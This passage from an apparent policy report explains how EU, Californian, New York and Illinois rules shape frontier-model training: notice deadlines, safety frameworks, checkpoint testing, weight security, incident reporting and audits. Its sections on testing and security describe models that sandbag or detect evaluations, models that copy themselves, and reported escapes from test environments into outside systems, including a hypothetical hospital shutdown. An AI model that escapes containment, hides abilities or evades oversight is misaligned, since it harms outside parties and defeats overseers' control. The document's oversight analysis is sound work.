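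In the invented example, Developer A names 1,000 of its 300,000 domains, about a third of 1%, which supports the complaint that the summary is thin. A novelist whose website is not on the list cannot tell from the summary whether the company used it. The Commission replies that the Act requires only a summary, which should be "generally comprehensive" without technical detail, and that the template must also protect trade secrets. It recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. This would help the novelist, but it is voluntary. A company that had ignored reservations would have the most reason to refuse.

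Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank in Brussels, called the Code's third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright and noted that the rules apply to models of every size. It accepted that models should not reproduce protected works directly or train on pirated content. The Commission can respond that small companies may list fewer domains and that the Code considers a signatory's size where a commitment requires proportionate measures. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called the template an "easy-to-use document", according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. Ease of use addresses complaints about the form better than complaints about lost data, because small developers must obey the same rights reservations as large ones and have less money to license replacements.

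Some evidence suggests that small size is not the main obstacle to publishing the summary. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). A company with billions in revenue is more likely to hesitate because a list of domains would show competitors, and lawyers for rights holders, where it got its data than because of cost.

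## Risk planning and testing before and during a run

In the EU, providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have duties that record-keeping alone cannot meet. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission, evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

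The tests and their dates come from the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, not from the AI Act itself. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. When it appeared in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models. The AI Office gave signatories a year to put all their commitments into practice, and that year ended on 2 August 2026. A company that has not signed can meet the Act's duties by other methods and on other dates.

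### The notice to the Commission

The duty to notify is in the Act itself, so it applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. The example run needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.05 × 10^25 in total. If the developer finishes its plan on Monday 1 March 2027, it knows that day that the model will pass 10^25, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, a week before pre-training starts on 22 March. The compute used would not pass the threshold until early May, more than a third of the way through reinforcement learning.

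A change of plan during a run can also start the two-week notification period. If the original plan had left out reinforcement learning, the total would have been 9.7 × 10^24, and the developer would not have had to notify the Commission. If it had then decided on 14 April to add reinforcement learning, it would have had until 28 April to notify.

The EU notice needs only the compute estimate and the method behind it. The paper *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could tell trusted partners more before a frontier run, including its expected start and end dates and whether the training data contains biological sequences.

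### The safety framework

The notice starts a second deadline for signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under its safety chapter, a company must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If the example developer sends its notice on 15 March, the framework is due on 12 April, three weeks into pre-training. The developer must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

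Training can continue while the company writes the framework. A company training its first model of this size would be drafting the framework in the opening weeks of training, unless it had started drafting before the run.

The framework has to cover:

- the points in development at which the company will run lighter tests, and why it chose them
- the levels of risk it will accept, and the safeguards it needs at each level
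- when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest level any of its models has reached
- whether outsiders, such as governments, influence its decisions to go ahead
- who in the company is responsible for risk
- how it will update the framework.

A company can use one framework for all its models, so later runs need much less writing. The company reviews the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it.

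The rules on responsibility affect the company's organization more than the document does. The usual way to meet them is to make at least one executive responsible for supporting and monitoring the risk work, and to keep that person out of research and product development. Companies in the EU's smaller size classes need only give the task to one member of their executive management. In either case, the company must give the people responsible the staff, money, information and computing power they need. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the division of responsibilities is the part of this commitment that most needs clarifying, and provides a checklist for it.

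### Risks and risk tiers

Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

The developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, it writes scenarios in which the harm could happen, then estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities.

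The company then divides each of the four risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. Suppose the example developer sets up ten practice computer networks, each defended about as well as a mid-sized company's. A model reaches the developer's upper cyber tier if it breaks into eight of them without human help. The Code also requires a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. The developer therefore decides to act when a model breaks into five.

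The company chooses these numbers. A lenient company could set the upper tier at ten networks out of ten, and the AI Office would have to argue that this is not "appropriate". Some frameworks also contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if rivals' models already create the same danger. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

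CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier were a main topic at an earlier meeting of signatories and the AI Office. These forecasts matter for training because safeguards take time to build. If the example developer expects its next model to break into five networks, it can build the stronger protections before the run, rather than discover the ability halfway through and possibly have to stop.

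### Lighter tests during training

Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risk throughout a model's life. The European Commission considers that life to begin with the large pre-training run, so small trial runs before it don't count. During training, the main tool is what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluation, which is usually automated and run at trigger points that the company can define by date, compute used or stage of development. The example developer might test seven times, once at each quarter of pre-training and three times during post-training.

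These tests do not have to meet the standards for the full assessment, and the company does not have to delay training while it waits for the results.

The legal basis for testing during training is weaker than for testing before release. The Act excludes development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission reads the preamble, under which providers should take measures along the entire lifecycle, to include development before release. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that the preamble cannot create a duty that is missing from the articles. That argument would have little practical use for a company that plans to release its model, since it must do the full assessment anyway and, without testing during training, would find any problem later, when it costs more to fix.

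### How a developer tests a checkpoint

The tests use a copy, so the original run carries on. For the example model, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The training software saves a checkpoint, as it does anyway. At two bytes per weight, the model's 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes.
2. An engineer copies the weights to a separate, isolated group of machines. This takes less than three minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second.
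3. The team briefly fine-tunes the copy, because a model fresh from pre-training continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions.
4. A program gives the copy thousands of questions and tasks, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and scores the results.
5. The team compares the scores with those of earlier checkpoints and with the score at which it has promised to act.
6. If a score is too high, specialists read the model's answers and run harder tests. If not, the team files the results.

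Suppose the tests consist of 20,000 tasks and the copy generates 10,000 tokens for each. That is 200 million tokens, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP at two operations per weight per token. Chips generate text at well below their peak speed because memory access slows every step. At 5% of peak, the tests would take about 225 chip-hours, or three and a half hours on 64 chips. Seven rounds would use about 0.02% of the 7.2 million chip-hours that pre-training takes. Tasks in which the model works with tools for hours need far more tokens, but even 50 times as many would raise the share to only about 1%.

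Chips are therefore a small part of the cost. Developers spend more on people who can write a good biology or hacking test and tell whether a high score means anything. Much of that work comes before the run, and developers can reuse it for later models. A small team could borrow tests from others, and the Code encourages companies to share methods.

A test result is also out of date by the time it arrives. If fine-tuning, testing and reading the answers take two days, pre-training has advanced by about 5%. Post-training will also add abilities that a raw checkpoint lacks. Both are reasons to act at a lower score during training than after it.

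Testing on a copy protects the run, but the model being tested can still harm outside systems. The break-in at Hugging Face began when an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken out of their testing environments and got into the systems of three organisations. The isolation in step 2 is therefore a separate safeguard, and a developer that rents ordinary cloud machines for its tests may have to build it.

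### The full assessment before release

Before a signatory places its model on the EU market, it must complete the full process of identifying and analysing the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and start again. The evaluations must be much more rigorous than the lighter tests. Evaluators must try hard to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it. This can mean giving the model tools, more time to think or extra fine-tuning. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly. Team members should have qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field, and outside evaluators must normally take part.

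Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, including time to design and debug the tests. In the example, pre-training ends on 28 April. If post-training ends three weeks later, on 19 May, evaluators who start from nothing that day will need until 16 June. If they have already built and debugged their tests on checkpoints and need only a last week with the finished model, they will be done on 26 May. The Code allows this because a company need not repeat earlier work that still holds. For a developer, the best practical argument for testing during training is that it leaves less work for the weeks when a finished model is waiting for release.

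The company then sends the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report describes the model and how the company trained it, gives the test results and explains why the company thinks the risks are acceptable. It must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a general outline of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can release the model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The office does not have to approve the report before release.

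After release, the company must repeat the assessment before it releases an update if further post-training would materially change what the model can do. It must also send a new report every six months for its most capable models, unless nothing has changed or it will release a better model in less than a month.

A model can qualify for a shorter route, with no outside evaluators or six-monthly report, if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The company must know the older model well, the new one must score no higher on relevant tests beyond a negligible margin, and no other known difference may add to the risk. The route suits a company that makes a cheaper version of its own older model. It is little help with a company's first model above 10^25 FLOP, because the company would need nearly complete information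 about someone else's model to make the comparison.

### What has to wait

| EU step | Deadline | Does training wait? | Does release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will pass 10^25 | No | No |
| Framework | Four weeks after the notice | No | Yes, for at least two weeks after approval |
| Lighter tests | The company's own trigger points | No, unless the risk is unacceptable or soon will be | No, unless the risk is unacceptable or soon will be |
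| Full assessment | Before release and before major updates | No, unless the risk is unacceptable or soon will be | Yes |
| Model report | Release day | No | Yes, at least for the interim report |

### When a bad result would stop the run

Signatories to the Code commit to continuing development only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. The more natural reading is that training may continue until the company has reason to think the risk is too high, because the Code requires the complete determination only in the full assessment and calls the tests during training "lighter-touch". However, the wording could also mean that training must stop at every trigger point until somebody signs off.

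Suppose the example developer tests a copy of the model on 19 April, three quarters of the way through pre-training, and it breaks into six of the ten networks, which is above the action score of five. The developer must now look more closely, and may have to carry out the full process early. It must also consider risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, because the commitment covers them. With a quarter of pre-training and all of post-training still to come, the developer would struggle to claim that the model will stay below eight.

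The next step depends on the safeguards the developer's framework requires for the upper tier. If they are all in place, the run continues. If the only thing missing is a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, training can continue and the release waits for the filter. Outsiders cannot yet send requests, so the risk seems acceptable while the model stays inside the company. But if the developer has yet to build the stronger protection against theft of the weights, or against the model escaping on its own, it has to stop training, because the danger already exists and grows with every further day of training. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, its 8,192 idle chips would cost about $390,000 a day, or $8 million for three weeks.

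The company makes this decision by its own criteria, and the AI Office would normally learn about it only from the model report. That gives a company racing its competitors a reason to judge the result leniently. A false or careless judgement can be held against the company later, since the report must explain the decision to proceed and the company must keep records of its key decisions.

Safeguards can also change how a developer trains a model, even if the run is never paused. The Code's examples include removing certain material from the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse some requests. None is compulsory, and most large developers already do some of this. A company that publishes its weights cannot enforce refusals, just as it cannot enforce filters on copyrighted text. It may therefore have to remove dangerous material from the data before the run and accept that the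 model will know less about the subject.

### California's lighter rule

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies. The company must review the results when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in its own work, but not when it decides whether to continue training. The law does not prescribe specific tests, trigger points or a minimum testing time. Developer D from the earlier comparison could write in its framework that it tests each model once, after post-training, and still appear to comply.

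Once D publishes the framework, though, it is legally bound to follow it. D could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it promised seven rounds of tests and ran four, but no penalty if it promised one round and ran four. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise D to promise little. The EU partly addresses this problem because the Code requires a framework to be state of the art and to name points for testing during development, and the AI Office can challenge a framework that falls short.

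OpenAI, which the California law covers, has put some pressure on the state to close the gap. Engadget reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed the state's earlier bill in 2024.

### What published frameworks promise

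Before any of these laws applied, companies were already promising to test models during training. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three company policies. The policies typically provided for tests during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions under which the company would halt development.

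The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how such a policy can treat training and release separately. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A company with this policy that also signs the Code would have to change little in its testing to comply, provided the AI Office accepted its thresholds.

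In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary of the company's EU framework. OpenAI's older policy remains the basis for its safety work, including practices that go beyond what the laws demand. Writing one document for two jurisdictions saves work. Keeping the older policy separate may also make promises that appear only there harder to enforce, because California's duty to follow a framework applies to the one the company publishes under the law.

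A *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) hosted on METR's website was written directly for the EU's structure. It defines trigger points for full and lighter evaluations throughout development and deployment.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches each safety measure in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from companies' public documents. This helps a developer see which measures it would be starting from scratch on. The comparison relies on what companies have written, so it cannot show whether they ran the tests, and the final Code differs from the draft.

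### How far each duty changes the programme

| Duty | Grade |
|---|---|
| EU notice | Paperwork |
| Framework, risk scenarios and tiers | Paperwork if the company already has them, otherwise an added step |
| People responsible for risk | Rebuilt part for a company that has to hire or reassign staff |
| Lighter tests during training | Added step |
| Full assessment | Added step, or a rebuilt part if it delays the release |
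| Model report | Paperwork |
| Continuing only if the risk is acceptable | No change after a good result; a rebuilt part if only the release waits; a changed run if training stops |
| California framework | Paperwork to publish; the work of following it depends on what the company promised |

The commitment to stop when risks are unacceptable is the only one that a test result can raise to the highest grade. A developer can make that less likely by building the next tier's safeguards before the run. Safeguards that remove training data or change post-training can also reach the highest grade if the developer would not otherwise have used them.

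### Are the tests good enough to require by law?

Critics can point to serious weaknesses in the tests. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which brought together more than 100 experts, notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk tests are hard to compare between companies because methods, baselines and report formats differ so much. If a test can overstate or understate risk, a law that depends on it may delay a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

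The EU rules require a company to use the best methods available, update them, leave a margin for error and explain its conclusion, but they do not set a pass mark. An imperfect test can still support a sensible decision under those rules, because it is much better at revealing a dangerous capability than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into six networks during testing, it has that ability. If it breaks into none, it may be incapable, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have noticed the test.

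According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Without those tests, the companies would have had less reason to add the safeguards.

The reply is less convincing against the concern about false reassurance. A company that wants a clean result can choose an easy test, stop early and truthfully report that it found nothing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. Lena proposes a public list of these choices, which providers would have to disclose but could still make as they liked. A developer that already writes a model report would need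 to add a few pages but not change its tests. Immature tests are a good reason to be wary of a law that approves a model because it scored well, but a much weaker reason to let companies skip testing.

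## Securing the model, reporting incidents and being audited

Tests and filters matter much less once somebody else has a copy of the weights. A thief can run the model without the filters and can often remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning. Security is also the duty most likely to make a developer rebuild part of its training programme, because it affects which machines the developer uses, who can log in to them and how files leave them.

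### What the Code requires for the weights

The security rules in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, cover systemic-risk models both during training and after release. A signatory first names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups without state backing, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with their own infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They must also include insiders, such as disgruntled staff, industrial spies who have obtained jobs, and AI models that try to copy themselves to other machines. Foreign intelligence services are not on the compulsory list, but the company must add any other attacker it expects.

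The Code then lists protective measures. These affect a training run most:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- explicit authorisation for each person and program with access to the weights, which the company checks at least every six months
- background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might reasonably obtain it
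- isolation around running models, and checks of the training data for tampering
- a security team that responds to alerts from all networks and devices.

Every checkpoint is a complete copy of the model, so a project like the K2 Team's leaves hundreds of copies to protect. A company following the Code would need to know where each one was, including any that engineers had moved to test machines.

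The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave. An intruder could copy the example developer's 200 gigabytes of weights in minutes over a fast connection. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the copy would take about 44 hours, giving the security team more time to notice.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the choice in its model report. It can also add protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

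### Who escapes the security rules

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The comparison applies to each version of a model separately, so even a leading model's early checkpoints are probably exempt. A developer could start pre-training under ordinary security and finish its stronger protections before the model overtakes the best open one. This is risky because moving to a more secure cluster partway through would interrupt the run.

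The exemption may cover a smaller developer's whole run. Since the best open-weight models are only about half a year behind closed ones in cyber ability, a company a year behind the leaders would probably be exempt. The Code does not define "inferior", though, so a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at chemistry would be a hard case.

This part of the Code has no lighter version for small companies, so a small signatory without the exemption has the same security list as a large one. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urge the Commission to update it or make the presumption quicker to contest.

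### Renting machines or sharing a cluster

The example developer plans to rent 8,192 chips from 22 March 2027. It can encrypt its weights on the rented machines, hold the keys itself, keep the register and decide which of its staff have access. But the cloud company controls the building and employs the technicians who can touch the machines, so the developer needs a contract that covers entry to the data centre, inspections and background checks, and evidence that the company does what it promised.

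The Code also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". This technique protects data inside the hardware while the chips process it, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. If the provider doesn't offer it, the developer must explain in its report why another measure is good enough.

A large cloud company will usually have standard answers to these questions, but a small provider that rents out spare chips cheaply may not. If the developer has to change providers, it must rebuild part of its programme, and if the move delays the planned 22 March start, the duty has changed the training run. Security can delay rich companies too, as with Anthropic's voluntary delay in 2026, which was partly to protect its weights better.

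Securing a model is harder on a shared cluster. On a typical university supercomputer, many research groups log in to the same machines and save files to the same storage, and the administrators can usually open anything. A team training a systemic-risk model there would need a closed section with its own storage and a short list of administrators. It would then lose one of the main advantages of sharing, the chance to borrow idle chips from other projects.

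Staffing may be the largest change. Five people did all the training work for the German-English model described earlier, and none of them could also watch for intruders at night. A team of that size would probably have to pay a security firm to do it.

### If the developer publishes the weights

Under the Code, the security duty ends when the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. A company that plans to publish must therefore protect the model until release day. This makes sense because the full risk assessment comes shortly before release and might persuade the company not to publish, which would no longer be an option if the weights had been stolen.

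Each strong open-weight release exempts any weaker closed model from the duty, including competitors' models. But if the publisher keeps training its own model and the new version surpasses every public one, the duty applies again to that version.

### State law on security

California's SB 53 requires far less detail. A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law does not specify which measures to use or which attackers to defend against. Because the developer is bound by whatever it writes, it has a reason to promise little, as with testing. Illinois will require frameworks to cover the same subject from 2028, according to the National Law Review (2026).

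California did not define "unreleased". The natural reading includes a model that customers use only through the company's servers, because the company has not released its weights. It is less clear whether the rule covers a training run in progress. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a checkpoint at 6 × 10^25 may not yet count as one, even though its developer is already a frontier developer. A sensible company would protect the checkpoint anyway, since it may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

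A smaller frontier developer has no security duty under the California law.

### Transparency reports at release

Under California law, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report has seven simple items, such as a way to contact the developer, the release date, the kinds of output the model produces and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

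Companies that already publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and tests, can include this information in it. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Giving a model to an outside group mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so a developer can have its model evaluated before the report exists.

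The Code requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and of the model report it sends to the AI Office only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A developer cannot lawfully release the model before making these reports. They are short, and the developer can draft them while the model is still in post-training.

### How quickly a developer must report an incident

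| Law or code | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
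| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

CIO Dive gives the New York reporting period, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state's 24-hour rule. The 24-hour warning goes to the authority suited to the danger, such as the police, while ordinary reports go to the state offices that administer the laws. The EU reporting periods start when the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident.

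Suppose that developer D, from the earlier comparison, has signed the Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027, its staff learn that an agent based on its frontier model has escaped from a test environment and shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient has died as a result. If other patients are still in danger, D must warn an authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must report the cyberattack to the AI Office by Saturday and the death by 15 April, although it could face the two-day limit if the damage to the hospital's systems is irreversible. Its report to California is due on 20 April.

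The Code and California law differ more sharply on theft of the weights alone. If an employee of D copied the weights to a private computer and nobody was hurt, the Code would require a report within five days. California would not require D to report it, because unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident there only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### What a developer has to log

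California's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, all of which a developer could fill in from memory. The first report under the Code must also include the chain of events, the harm, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

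Nobody can reconstruct most of this afterwards, as the Code itself notes, because the information may already be lost or overwritten. A developer would want logs of:

- each access to the weights, with the person or program, the device and the amount of data that moved
- the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, labelled with the model's version
- network traffic leaving the training and test environments
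- the time at which staff learned each important fact, since the deadlines depend on it.

The trillion tokens that the example developer's model generates during reinforcement learning are cheap to store, because at about four bytes each they take up 4 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. Customers' conversations are harder to keep, because contracts and privacy law may require the company to delete them. The Code requires signatories to keep the relevant incident documentation for at least five years, but not every conversation. A company therefore needs a way to preserve the relevant records as soon as it suspects an incident.

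A 72-hour deadline includes weekends, so a developer always needs someone on call who can recognise a reportable incident and has the authority to report it. Large companies already have such people. A firm of 30 may need a new on-call rota, staffed by engineers who would otherwise be running the training.

A developer that publishes its weights has no logs of what other people do with the model. The Code tells signatories to look for incidents in sources such as press reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to them.

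### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, for example to write code for its next model. California does not require a transparency report for this, because internal use does not count as deployment. But a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it submits to the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The framework must also explain how the company manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

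For a company that already assesses its internal models, the summary only adds paperwork. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send one, but they must report critical safety incidents that happen during internal use.

The Code's risk assessment, security and incident commitments cover the whole life of a model, including its developer's internal use. A signatory must also tell the AI Office in its model report how it has used the model to develop or test other models. The AI Office normally receives this information at release, so the EU learns about internal use later than California does.

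### Outside testing under the Code

Before release, a signatory must normally have outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need subject expertise, technical skill and proper information security, and must not depend on the company for money, operations or management.

Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, time and information. This may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, because it could use the questions to prepare its next model for the tests.

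Outside testing can conflict with security, because each evaluator is another person with access to a dangerous version of the model. The Code tells companies to take this into account. One solution is for evaluators to work on the developer's isolated machines, which is safer but requires the developer to build an environment for them.

If the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, it can go ahead without one, but only if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The example developer would have to open such a call by 21 April for it to close by the end of post-training on 19 May, and the evaluators would still need weeks to work, so it would do better to start looking before pre-training begins. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for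 help.

California has no such requirement. A large frontier developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and report the extent of their involvement with each model, which may be none.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer if that is later. Latham & Watkins (2026) note that California and New York have no equivalent. The auditor must have shown expertise in frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini.

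The audit checks the company's conduct rather than testing the model. According to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a related California bill, the Illinois report must say whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess internal controls. If developer D's framework promises seven rounds of tests, the auditor will want to see seven sets of results and find out who acted on them. D doesn't need to change its tests if it ran them as promised.

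The audit therefore strengthens enforcement but not the framework itself. A company that follows a weak framework exactly could receive a clean report. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so outsiders can at least read what the auditor checked.

Training can continue during the audit, and the law does not require a clean report before the next run or release.

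### California's verifiers and auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who assess AI companies. Neither requires a developer to hire them.

The first, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), tells the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as able to assess the risks of AI models. An audit can be evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, so hiring one of these auditors does not guarantee a developer protection.

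The second, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and individuals may not audit a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. Auditors must disclose in their reports what they could not examine, and keep the supporting records for ten years.

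Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency in September to move faster. It must publish the verifiers' criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The second deadline is a month before the first Illinois audits fall due, although auditors do not need Californian registration to work under the Illinois law. The order also asked experts whether the state should require verifiers to work on site, a question for new legislation.

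### Who pays, and whether there are enough auditors

In practice, developers pay for their audits under all these arrangements. California's verification organisations may charge the company they assess a reasonable market rate, provided the fee does not depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, especially when only a handful of companies buy such audits. Anthropic's proposed framework, which the California committee quotes, suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent of any one developer.

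The supply of auditors is a more immediate problem. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter the committee quotes. They were opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, so they had an interest in making auditing sound premature. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), who favour oversight, conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

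Outside testing in the EU would occupy roughly four to eleven full-time teams if 5 to 15 providers each released two leading models a year. Each model would need outside tests for the four compulsory risks, for a total of 40 to 120 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took 20 business days, one team could complete about 11 a year. Some releases would need no outside tests because they would qualify as similarly safe models. The number of teams is small, but each needs rare skills, and several companies may want the same team in the same month.

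Illinois needs fewer people, perhaps one audit team for each of a handful of companies. Accounting firms know how to audit internal controls but would have to hire or work with specialists to show the required expertise in AI safety. Many of those specialists work for the developers, and California's 12-month rule would prevent them from auditing a recent employer but not its competitors.

### Grades for large and smaller developers

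| Duty | Large developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security under the Code | Added step if its clusters are already restricted, otherwise a rebuilt part; a changed run if the start has to wait | Rebuilt part, or a changed run if it has to switch providers and start later; nothing if a better open-weight model exists |
| Weight security under the California and Illinois laws | Paperwork to describe; the work depends on what it promises | No duty |
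| Transparency report | Paperwork | Paperwork |
| Incident reports | Added step | Added step, or a rebuilt part if it has to reorganise staff to be on call |
| Summaries of internal-use risk in California | Paperwork if it already assesses the risk, otherwise an added step | No duty |
| Outside testing under the Code | Added step, or a rebuilt part if the release moves | Rebuilt part if it has to build a test environment or move the release, otherwise an added step |
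| Illinois audit | Added step | No duty |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty | No duty |

The Code's rows apply to companies that have signed it. Other providers of systemic-risk models still owe adequate cybersecurity under the AI Act itself.

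## What compliance costs a smaller developer

The grades do not measure cost. An added step may take a few days at a company with a safety department but require a new employee at a company without one. Published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act range from less than 0.1% to 17% of a developer's spending. They differ so widely mainly because they count different work and divide its cost by different totals.

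### Estimates for the EU's rules

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the AI Act, cites 17% as the most that compliance might add to development costs, and a maximum of €400,000 for bringing a system or model into compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues of the total expense of an AI system. The Act the Commission proposed that year had no rules for general-purpose models.

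The 17% figure makes little sense for a large training run. One estimate puts the investment behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at about €457 million. Adding 17% would cost another €78 million, enough to pay almost 390 people €200,000 each for a year.

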